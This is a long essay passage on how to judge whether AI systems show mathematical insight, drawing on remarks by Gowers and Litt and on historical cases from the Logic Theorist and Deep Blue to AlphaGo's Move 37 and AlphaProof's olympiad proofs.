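*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, May 2026) collects nine mathematicians' reactions to an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture. One of them, Timothy Gowers, asked whether human mathematicians still had any capability that AI lacked. He thought the answer would almost certainly be "quantitative rather than qualitative." In his view, we are unlikely to find something that people can do and current models cannot do even in principle. We might find things that people do much more efficiently, but he thought even this was not obviously true of a model that had just solved a major open problem, and would be hard to demonstrate.

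Comparing efficiency requires a measure of how hard a proof is to find. Gowers's research group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge has discussed an informal one called "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts." Roughly, a proof's difficulty is the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. This length is measured in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

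An expert without the hints could still try all 2^k possible series of k bits. The group therefore adjusts the measure to something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hints. Ten bits of hints give 1,024 possibilities, while 40 bits give more than a trillion.

Gowers imagines a book of hints in which the most frequently useful ones have the shortest codes. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit. But one bit is too few when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. If a mathematician thinks there is a 5% chance that the conjecture is false, learning that it is false gives them about 4.3 bits of information. Gowers accepts that the measure needs to allow for surprise and for the time spent exploring wrong series of hints.

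Gowers guessed that an expert would have needed a fairly short series of hints to find the unit distance disproof. He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related Erdős problem, on how few different distances a set of points can have, would have needed a much longer one. If so, AI may have an advantage in problems that reward wide knowledge and patience, provided that the proofs don't need too many hints. Gowers called this wild speculation and did not expect it to stay true for long. He also pointed out that people find it very hard to discover proofs that need many hints, so they would struggle to compete with AI even if its progress stopped.

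Nobody has calculated this measure for a real proof, and it would depend on which experts one chose, because a hint that is obvious to a number theorist may mean nothing to a geometer. But it helps explain why Gowers's word "quantitative" should not be very reassuring. If one system can find proofs that need 20 bits of hints and its successor can find proofs that need 40, the difference is one of degree, but the older system would have to try about a million times as many possibilities to close the gap by guessing.

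In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers was more definite about where people might still be ahead. He thought that LLMs tend to try many approaches, not necessarily very original ones, until they get lucky, whereas a good mathematician has a "nose" for which approaches are getting somewhere and abandons the rest early. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it would often say that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions without obvious progress.

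He suspected that the models might be using methods that would be far too inefficient for a person, and compensating with speed and knowledge. If so, the inefficiency would show up only in problems that require a deep search with many branches. He did not rule out that the models would learn through training to sense which approaches are promising, possibly within a year or two.

### Whether new theory is a different kind of work

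We can also judge an advance by what a system produces, rather than by how it finds a proof, which is where budgets and hints matter. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts recent AI results into two groups, counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. On that account, a system that built a new theory would be doing something AI had not done before.

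Before AI had solved any famous open problem, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview what would impress him. His list included an interesting new definition, a conjecture about some new phenomenon, the beginnings of a theory, and a technique with no precursor that he could find in the literature. A proof that automated a huge number of cases would not have impressed him in the same way, because people had already produced such proofs with computers. He also expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to involve objects and theories that did not yet exist.

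Litt saw a continuum between using techniques and inventing them, and suggested that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together in some way. He said that inventing one takes time. He has seldom had a brilliant idea that simply solved a problem, and when a solution has come to him in the middle of the night, it has usually been after months of work. He was not sure he could trust his own introspection about whether anything else was needed.

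Litt began thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023. In the meantime he had also learned new techniques and become a better mathematician. He said that when people meet a new mathematical object, they "make friends with it" by playing with examples. He believed that the models of the time could look up a paper about the object but couldn't become familiar with it in this way unless somebody trained a new model. If he was right, letting a model run for longer would not give it everything a mathematician gains over eight years.

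Even a human proof can be hard to place on the continuum. In *Remarks*, Litt gives Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture as an example of a well-known problem solved by a fairly short, clever argument. In the interview, he used the same proof as an example of a new idea, because it introduced the polynomial method, which has been hugely influential. Both descriptions are fair, because the proof was a clever argument when it appeared and became the start of a technique when other people built on it.

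Gangloff thinks creative mathematical insight differs in kind from what current AI systems do. In his view, they recombine known moves and search through the results, which works when the problem has already settled what type of thing to look for. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that have improved on known mathematical constructions, are told to find a set, for example, or a sequence. More computing power lets them search that type more thoroughly, but it never gives them a new type. Turing, by contrast, first had to see a person calculating as something mathematics could study at all, rather than choose among existing ways to formalise computation. Gangloff concludes that scaled-up recombination will never produce a new *primitive*, by which he means a basic concept that is not just another combination of old ones.

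He calls this a bet and says he would lose it if scaled-up search alone produced a genuinely new primitive. His view of Turing's kind of work would also be wrong if a system proposed a new category of object, rather than a new member of an old category, and the consequences later vindicated the proposal. As of August 2026 he knew of no such case.

The argument probably does not apply to language models. FunSearch searches for a type of output that is fixed in advance, but a language model can write any definition that fits into a text. Mathlib defines both groups and Turing machines in Lean's single language for definitions, so in that sense every new concept already belongs to a type that a model can search. Gangloff makes a better point when he says that nothing in a model's training singles out one of the practices described in its training data as worth formalising. But that makes a new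 primitive unlikely, not impossible, so his disagreement with Litt and Gowers is about how unlikely it is.

His test also leaves room for argument, because every definition is built from existing pieces and a sceptic could dismiss almost any candidate as one more combination. Gowers notes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that a good deal of respectable human mathematics combines existing knowledge and techniques. He also expects AI to become good at building theories and formulating definitions soon.

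### Transfer to unrelated fields

If a system that learns to solve combinatorics problems also gets better at algebraic geometry, it has probably learned something more general than a set of tricks for combinatorics. This kind of transfer is useful as evidence about what the system has learned, but on its own it is only an increase in range, which is a difference of degree.

Litt saw little of it when he spoke to Epoch AI. On a question in combinatorics, the models made a real attempt. In algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for the statement, or something close to it, and then added one or two steps of reasoning. A graduate student with the same knowledge would have done much more. Litt suspected that the models had more training data for some subjects and did better when they could explore a question by writing code. He said this was an impression, not a measurement,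 and the models have improved a great deal since.

A model can improve in many fields at once without transfer. Wei and colleagues describe a test covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 billion or more did much better. The larger models may have acquired a general ability to reason, or they may have had room to memorise more facts about all 57 subjects.

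A lack of transfer would not rule out insight either. Litt doubts that any other mathematician can prove exactly the theorems he proves, and there are many theorems he could not prove. We do not usually conclude that a great geometer lacks insight just because she is bad at number theory.

### What an observer would have to see

To show that a new result is a jump from the trend, an observer needs results from enough earlier systems to draw the trend before the new result arrives. All the systems should have the same tools and number of attempts, and the scoring should give partial credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the jump should persist when the metric, the prompt or the subset of problems changes, and that it is more convincing if somebody can identify its mechanism.

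To show that a problem was out of the older system's reach, researchers have to run that system on it many times with a reliable checker. Even if it fails all 1,000 of 1,000 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and it might well succeed within a few thousand more. It would also help to give the older system the key idea as a hint. If it can then finish the proof, it lacked the idea, and if it can't, the new system must be better at other things too. Gowers suggests using less powerful models with limited exposure to the mathematical literature, because they are less likely to be recalling the idea.

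New theory would require a concept or technique that was not specified in the problem and that specialists cannot trace to earlier work. Other people would then have to find it useful. Litt suggests waiting five years and counting the new results that depend on it. Gowers's quicker test is whether a proof surprises him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. That problem is to find how many points one can choose from a certain kind of high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The solution far surpassed the previous bounds by a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians quickly began exploring what else the method could do.

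To test whether training in one field transfers to a second, the observer should choose the second field before looking at any results, and should know how much of it was in the training data. The observer should compare the same model before and after its training in the first field, and give both versions the definitions and theorems of the second field, so that neither does better only because it has memorised more facts.

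## How were earlier machines judged when they seemed to show insight?

People were calling machines creative in the 1950s, long before anyone could run comparisons of this kind. They usually judged from one striking result and a sense of how hard it would have been for a person. They repeatedly made two mistakes. They saw insight in what was really a search or, in one case, a software fault. They also often decided that a machine had not done much once they learned how it worked.

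### A shorter proof than Russell's

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first AI program, to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. Shrager explains in *Executable Archaeology* (2026) that no computer had yet run the program, and that family members and students acted out parts of it by hand. Computer runs began late that year, and the program went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*.

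The Logic Theorist's proof of Theorem 2.85 was shorter than Russell and Whitehead's, which took six steps and relied on three earlier theorems. People often date the program's proof to 1956, but Shrager traces it to the runs of 1957. The theorem says that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, shows that this is easy to prove by cases. If p is true, the conclusion holds at once. If p is false, "p or q" amounts to q and "p or r" amounts to r, so the theorem reduces to "if q implies r, then q implies r". Newell and Simon did not let the program use this argument, because they wanted to model how people reason from fixed axioms.

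The program worked by substituting expressions into axioms, swapping expressions for their definitions and looking for statements that would imply its goal. For example, it proved that if P implies not-P, then not-P. It put not-P in place of A in the axiom "if A or A, then A", then rewrote "not-P or not-P" as "P implies not-P", using the book's definition of implication. Shrager got a 1963 version running again, and it proved 16 of 23 theorems in a few seconds on a laptop.

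Russell told Simon in a letter of September 1957 that the machine delighted him, according to Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 80427* (2011). Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010) also quotes him as wishing that he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand." But the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper containing the proof. Some accounts say the journal would not publish a proof with a program as coauthor, and others say the reason was that a new proof of such an elementary theorem was not notable. Pratt could not establish which was right.

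Pratt thinks the journal could have justified publication on historical grounds, because no computer had improved on a published proof before. That seems fair, but being first does not show insight. Russell and Whitehead had hundreds of pages of proofs to write and probably did not look for the shortest version of each, so improving on one was not much of a test.

### The triangle and its mirror image

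Many people remember a proof about triangles as the first sign of machine creativity. It proves that a triangle with two equal sides also has equal angles at its base. In the usual school proof, you draw a line from the top of the triangle to the base and show that the two halves match.

The ingenious proof compares the triangle with its mirror image and needs no extra line. If the triangle is ABC, with AB equal to AC, the mirror image is ACB. Side AB of the original equals side AC of the image, side AC of the original equals side AB of the image, and both triangles have the same angle at A. Two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

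*From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 2016) quotes a writer who used the story to reproach teachers for suppressing children's creativity while researchers tried to build it into machines. But the Greek geometer Pappus had the proof in about 320 AD, according to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012). In the nineteenth century Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) made fun of it by imagining Euclid objecting that it had "too much of the Irish Bull about it", an Irish bull being an absurdly self-contradictory statement.

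It isn't clear that a machine found the proof. Pratt says it came from Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, not from the Logic Theorist, which some websites credit. But according to ThatsMaths, Marvin Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that he had produced it himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". Gelernter's program may have found it as well, but if so, it did so a few years after Minsky and about 16 centuries after Pappus.

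A program could also reach this proof without the striking idea a person needs, which is to treat one triangle as two. A program that stores triangles as ordered lists of letters and tests every pair of lists for congruence will compare ABC with ACB automatically.

### How much Lenat supplied to AM

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, was an early candidate for theory building because it proposed concepts and conjectures instead of proving theorems. It began with elementary ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM used rules to vary concepts and estimate whether the results were interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied it to how many divisors a number has, it picked out numbers with exactly two, which are the primes.

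Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM to illustrate their wider complaint that AI researchers kept building impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". If readers cannot tell which rules produced the results, they cannot tell whether general rules led AM to the prime numbers or whether Lenat had, perhaps unintentionally, written rules that would lead it there. Lenat accepted that AM had about 150 rules by one way of counting, rather than 243, and that some were very big.

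Lenat and Harris (1977) had openly recommended giving up some uniformity in such systems to gain the power that comes from knowing the task thoroughly. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the program's share of the credit hard to separate from its author's. Boden's twelve-year-old poet would get less credit if an adult had steered the conversation, and Lenat was involved in AM's work throughout. AM may still have made discoveries, but the list of them, however remarkable, was poor evidence of what the program could do without him.

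### The Robbins conjecture

In October 1996 a program solved a problem that good mathematicians had failed to solve for about 60 years. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had conjectured that three equations are enough to give all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In these equations, x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x". Under the first two, the order and grouping of terms in a sum make no difference. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

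Robbins could not prove his conjecture, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students. EQP, a theorem prover that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved it after an eight-day search. Beeson notes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the proof was only fifteen lines long and that nobody noticed for a day that the run had succeeded. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page, under a headline about "reasoning power", and said that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. According to Argonne, McCune's colleague Larry Wos agreed that the program showed reasoning power and considered the result far more important than beating chess masters.

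People had done more of the work than the headline suggested. In the early 1980s, Steve Winker had shown that the conjecture would follow if every algebra obeying the three equations contained elements C and D such that n(C + D) = n(C). McCune (1996) explains in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that EQP only had to prove that such a pair exists. It assumed that there was none and combined equations until it reached a contradiction.

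McCune had also narrowed the search. EQP constantly had to find substitutions that would make two expressions equal, and he restricted which ones it kept. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives an example in which two short expressions have 1,044,569 such substitutions and EQP kept 139. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune as saying that finding the proof wasn't a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He had made many runs, studied the output and adjusted the settings between them.

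So the *Times* gave the process too much credit. It was also wrong to say that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* says that many had been quite difficult. EQP extended what theorem provers could do, and its success can be explained without a new kind of ability.

Others gave the machine too little credit. Six days after the story appeared, Dubuque (1996) reposted an old message about brute force and intuition in chess and mathematics, remarking that "Nothing new needs to be said" in light of the proof. Some people wondered whether humans had really tried to find one. Beeson says these discussions soon ended, because Tarski had studied the problem and none of the would-be critics could find a proof themselves.

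### A bug in Deep Blue

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a six-game match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He won the first game, but near the end the machine made a move he could not explain. Boyd recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. Kasparov resigned the next game in a position he could have drawn, according to UALR Public Radio (2014), and went on to lose the match.

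Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told Silver that a bug had caused the move. MacSurfer reports that the program had failed to select a move, so it chose one at random.

Kasparov's inference would have been reasonable if his opponent had been a person. A grandmaster usually has a reason for playing a strange move, and the stronger the player, the deeper that reason is likely to be. The inference fails for a machine that can play superbly on one move and malfunction on the next.

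People have embellished the story of the bug in retelling it. Boyd points out that nobody can know how much the move affected Kasparov's later play. Finley, writing for *Wired*, connects the bug with grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined move that defended "while ahead", but Deep Blue was losing the first game, so Seirawan must have meant a different move. Beeson mentions people who said that Kasparov lost only because he became nervous and blundered. Whatever the effect of the bug or his nerves, Deep Blue played well enough to beat the world champion over six games.

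### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one) further from the edge than players usually do. A professional commentator shifted the stone on his display board because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly.

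Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, called the move "a moment of inspiration", according to Google Arts & Culture.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that the famous figure of 1 in 10,000 was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human would play its move 37. AlphaGo had first learned the game from thousands of expert games, so it could predict what people would play. A low estimate therefore shows only that a move is unexpected, and a pointless move would get one too. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Such moves are also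 more common than the odds suggest. If 200 of the legal moves in a typical position each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human will play one of them on 2% of turns, or about twice in a game of 100 turns.

People have since re-examined the move with stronger programs. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, reports that a recent version gives the move a probability of about 25% before doing any search. The possible continuations are fairly simple, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be good 50 or 100 moves later, and the developer doubts that any program or person could work that out by brute force alone. However, the move hardly changed KataGo's assessment of the game, other moves were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine. The developer places Move 37 on a continuum with the moves that a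 top professional finds and a strong amateur would not consider.

KataGo is a different program, so this is indirect evidence about AlphaGo, but it suggests that admirers overrated the move's importance and that anyone who attributed it to brute force was wrong about how AlphaGo found it. KataGo's developer says today's Go programs are weakest in sharp tactical fights that require exact calculation, where professionals can still sometimes outcalculate them. Their great strength is judgement, which people used to think machines would lack.

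Players have learned a lot from these programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research that found more innovative openings and better moves in human games between 2018 and 2021. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean Army players without access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Reuse of this kind counts in favour of a new idea. However, KataGo's developer suspects that players gained more from quick, reliable feedback on their mistakes than from any big strategic change.

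### What knowing the mechanism should change

Another contributor to the same discussion recalls that, before AlphaGo, people commonly said computers would not master Go for a long time because they lacked intuition. Afterwards, one could say either that AlphaGo had intuition or that Go had never required it. The contributor complains that nobody had defined intuition, so people fitted the word's meaning to whatever AlphaGo did.

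Dean and Naibo (2024) argue more carefully against reading too much into machine results. They hold that discovering proofs is inherently difficult, and that results from theorem provers, solvers for yes-or-no problems and LLMs don't count against this because they come from brute force search. They may be right about the general difficulty, but "brute force" can include searches that are selective or that produce real ideas. EQP discarded almost all the substitutions available to it, and a mechanical search produced the chessboard argument that Heule and colleagues noticed in their program's output.

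We should think less of a machine if we learn that the crucial step came from somewhere else. Winker supplied such a step for EQP, Lenat may have supplied several for AM, and Deep Blue made its strange move by chance. Finding a mechanism is not in itself a reason to think less of the machine, since human insight presumably has one too. Poincaré thought his own insight consisted of unconsciously sorting through combinations.

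### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A better approach is to look inside the system for knowledge it can reuse. Google DeepMind later adapted the methods of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, for its mathematics system AlphaProof. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network contained many of the concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

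They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each board position. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one it had considered and rejected, then searched for the simplest v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and rejected lines. Such a direction might correspond to a goal of AlphaZero's play.

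Most of these candidates were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested whether it then chose the full version's moves in new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

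Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen three moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing.

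The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. There were only four players and no comparison group, so this is suggestive at best. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. They also say that in the bishop puzzle, AlphaZero's concept combined familiar elements in a new way. They found it hard to say exactly what the examples of that concept had in common.

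The weaker version of AlphaZero provides better evidence, because the researchers could include a control. It improved significantly less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when they trained it on examples of a concept. The positions in the final test were new to it, so it could not have memorised the answers. AlphaZero had learned something that applied across positions, which nobody could have established from a single brilliant move.

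## What did the mathematical olympiads show about creativity?

AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, first drew wide attention at the 2024 IMO. An olympiad is a better place to look for insight than a Go board because the machine has to write out an argument, and readers can compare the ideas in it with those in people's solutions to the same problem.

### Six unfamiliar problems

On each of the IMO's two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, usually one easy, one medium and one hard. Graders mark each solution from 0 to 7. They give partial credit sparingly, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Over the decade before 2025, gold required five complete solutions in most years and four in the rest, according to Epoch AI.

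National coaches choose the problems and try hard to avoid familiar ones. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International*, an online discussion of AlphaProof's results, quotes a former US coach who explained that the group drops a proposed problem when someone finds a similar one in an obscure old competition. Students who have learned by imitating worked examples often get stuck when they first try such problems. The coach therefore thought that AlphaProof's success "strikes at the heart of discovery."

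The number theorist Kevin Buzzard was less impressed. When *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the proofs to Lean's users, he replied that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for every IMO problem, and that nobody ever needs calculus or group theory. The two views are compatible, because a contestant may have to find an unexpected use for a known technique to solve a new problem but doesn't have to invent a theory.

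Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of each problem. On his scale, 5 is very easy by IMO standards, 30 is medium-hard, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". The ratings are one expert's opinion of how hard people find a problem.

### How AlphaProof worked

People translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand. Some problems ask for an unknown value as well as a proof, and the Lean theorem that Google DeepMind published for problem 6 already contains the value. Some readers therefore suspected that people had supplied it. Gowers, who helped mark the solutions, explained that the system had generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and then worked on a shortlist.

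AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. A neural network estimates which steps are promising, a search explores where they lead, and Lean checks the result. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage for hard problems, in which the system generates variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and trains on its successes. It therefore changes its own network while working on a problem, which an ordinary language model does not do.

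AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Burnham thought the extra time was unimportant because engineers can usually speed up what a machine can already do.

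### Problem 6 of 2024

Only five of the 609 contestants fully solved problem 6. It concerns functions f that turn each rational number (a whole number or fraction) into another. Such a function is *aquaesulian* if, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The problem is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies, where f is an aquaesulian function. The answer is two. A full solution needs a proof that no aquaesulian function gives more than two values, and an example of one that gives two.

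The International Mathematical Olympiad's official guide, *Problems with Solutions* (2024), gives the example of a function f that splits x into a whole number and a fractional part between 0 and 1, then subtracts the fractional part from the whole number. Then f(0.3) = 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Since −0.3 is −1 + 0.7, f(−0.3) = −1 − 0.7 = −1.7, and the two results add up to −2. The sum f(x) + f(−x) is −2 for every x that isn't whole and 0 for every whole x.

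To rule out a third value, people first work out the general properties of such functions. Setting y = x makes the two equations the same, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x. With some more work, they can show that f never sends two numbers to the same value, f(0) = 0, and f(−f(−x)) = x. Therefore f is a bijection, meaning that every number is the value of f at exactly one point.

The function f can be drawn as arrows from each number to its value under f. Every number has one arrow coming in and one going out. Under the aquaesulian condition, an arrow joins x + f(y) and f(x) + y, in one direction or the other. It follows that f(x) + f(−x) equals the number that x's arrow leads to minus the number whose arrow leads to x.

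Suppose two different nonzero gaps exist, u at x and v at y. Let x′ and y′ be the numbers just before x and y. Applying the condition to the pairs (x′, y) and (x, y′) shows that arrows join x + y to both x′ + y′ + v and x′ + y′ + u. One of these must come just before x + y and the other just after. Applying the condition once more shows that u and v are equal or one of them is zero, which is a contradiction.

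AlphaProof took a very different approach, which Burnham examined in *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a post on his blog, Lemmata. Its solution applies the condition repeatedly to particular numbers and, as far as he could tell, proves nothing general about f. Each use splits the argument in two because of the "or", so ten uses could produce as many as 1,024 cases. AlphaProof worked through the cases until none was left.

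Burnham called this proof a complete grind. The proof is correct, but it does little to explain why the theorem holds beyond showing that all the cases were checked. Burnham suspected that the training was partly responsible, because it rewarded any proof that worked.

He also pointed out, correctly, that none of the guide's seven solutions looks like AlphaProof's. But all seven begin by proving that f is a bijection and differ only in how they finish. AlphaProof missed one structural idea that all seven share, which is a weaker contrast than if it had differed from seven independent human approaches.

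### What Gowers was praising

Gowers said at the time that it was very impressive for the program to find "a non-obvious construction like this". Google DeepMind published the remark without saying which construction he meant.

There are two obvious candidates for the construction that Gowers praised. One is the example function that problem 6 requires, which Burnham himself said is not trivial to find. The other is in the geometry problem, where AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E to the diagram so that the angle AEB is a right angle. Geometers call that a construction too. The long case analysis that Burnham criticised isn't a construction in either sense, so Gowers was almost certainly praising a different piece of work.

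But a good example is weaker evidence of insight than a good explanation, because a system can propose many candidate functions and use Lean to reject the bad ones.

A second remark by Gowers is harder to explain away. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that he had thought finding "magic keys", the clever tricks that unlock a problem, was probably a bit beyond AlphaProof. He was surprised that it had found them once or twice.

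Problem 2 has a key of this kind. The task is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only answer is a = b = 1. The key is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1, a number that does not appear in the problem. This number shares no factor with a or b except 1, so by a theorem of Euler's there are exponents for which the powers of both a and b leave remainder 1. If n is one less than such an exponent, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it must divide their eventual common divisor. If n equals such an exponent, ab + 1 must therefore divide both b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only when a and b are both 1.

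AlphaProof found this trick, and its argument closely follows one of the official solutions. But the trick is hard to see in the Lean code, and anyone who judged AlphaProof by its style would have missed it. The mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof opens by applying induction to the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and then gives the whole substantive argument inside the first case. He was amazed that a system taking such "stupid steps" had still headed towards a genuine solution.

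Burnham tested how remarkable the idea was by giving it to o4-mini-high, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the time. The model had failed at problem 2 in about a dozen attempts, but it wrote a valid proof when he told it to consider remainders on division by ab + 1. So it had lacked only that idea, and Burnham suspected that a little more training would have been enough for it to find that too.

### The snail

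AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. In one of them, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can get across.

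He needs only three. On the first attempt, he walks along the second row until he meets its monster. Suppose it isn't at the edge. The rest of its column is safe, so he only has to get underneath it. He can go down on the left of the monster and step across below it, or do the same on the right. The third row has only one monster, which can't block both routes. (If the first monster is at the edge, he needs a different plan, in which he comes down the board like a staircase.)

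No technique from the syllabus leads to this, and the tempting answers are much larger. Yet about a third of the contestants got full marks on the snail problem, compared with five people on problem 6. Chen rated the snail problem 35 for difficulty and gave problem 6 a 40. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but failed the snail problem, which many more contestants could do. Burnham later gave the snail problem to o4-mini-high 100 times, and it failed every time, which makes a success rate much above 3% unlikely.

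The other problem that AlphaProof missed, problem 3, concerns a list of numbers that starts arbitrarily and then continues by a rule: each new number is how many times the previous one has appeared so far. Contestants had to show that every second number eventually falls into a repeating pattern. Steve Newman, who was on the US team in the 1980s, described his own attempt in Second Thoughts' *What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem* (2024). He worked out examples and guessed that 1 must always be the most common number, but found he was wrong when he started the list with 1, 2, 2. With no plan left, he proved whatever minor facts he could, then redrew the list as a table that tracked only the small numbers.

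Burnham considers inventing such a table a kind of creativity, because the solver creates a structure that the problem doesn't supply. Google DeepMind's team thought AlphaProof might be close to earning a single point on this problem and let it run for an extra day, without success.

Lean may partly explain these failures. The team needed more than a day just to state the snail problem in Lean, because the notion of a strategy is natural to people but awkward to formalise. A system that works only in Lean might fail at such a problem because it is hard to express in the language, even if the system could have found the idea.

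### Burnham's forecasts for 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from problems that it could grind out, and a 5% chance of impressing anyone with its creativity. He saw a 60% chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest.

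Google and OpenAI then announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. The company Harmonic solved those five as well, with a system that writes formal proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives Burnham's reading of the language models' solutions:

| Problem | Chen's rating | How people see it | What the language models did |
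|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Easy after a single insight | Got there with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | A grind | Ground it out |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious approach works | Took the same approach |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Took the same approach |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious approach works | Took the same approach |
| 6 | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | Failed to find the answer |

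The models solved problem 3, which literally fulfilled one of the forecasts Burnham had given a 5% chance. They did better than he expected, but he had chosen problems 3 and 6 because they are usually very hard, and that year's problem 3 was not.

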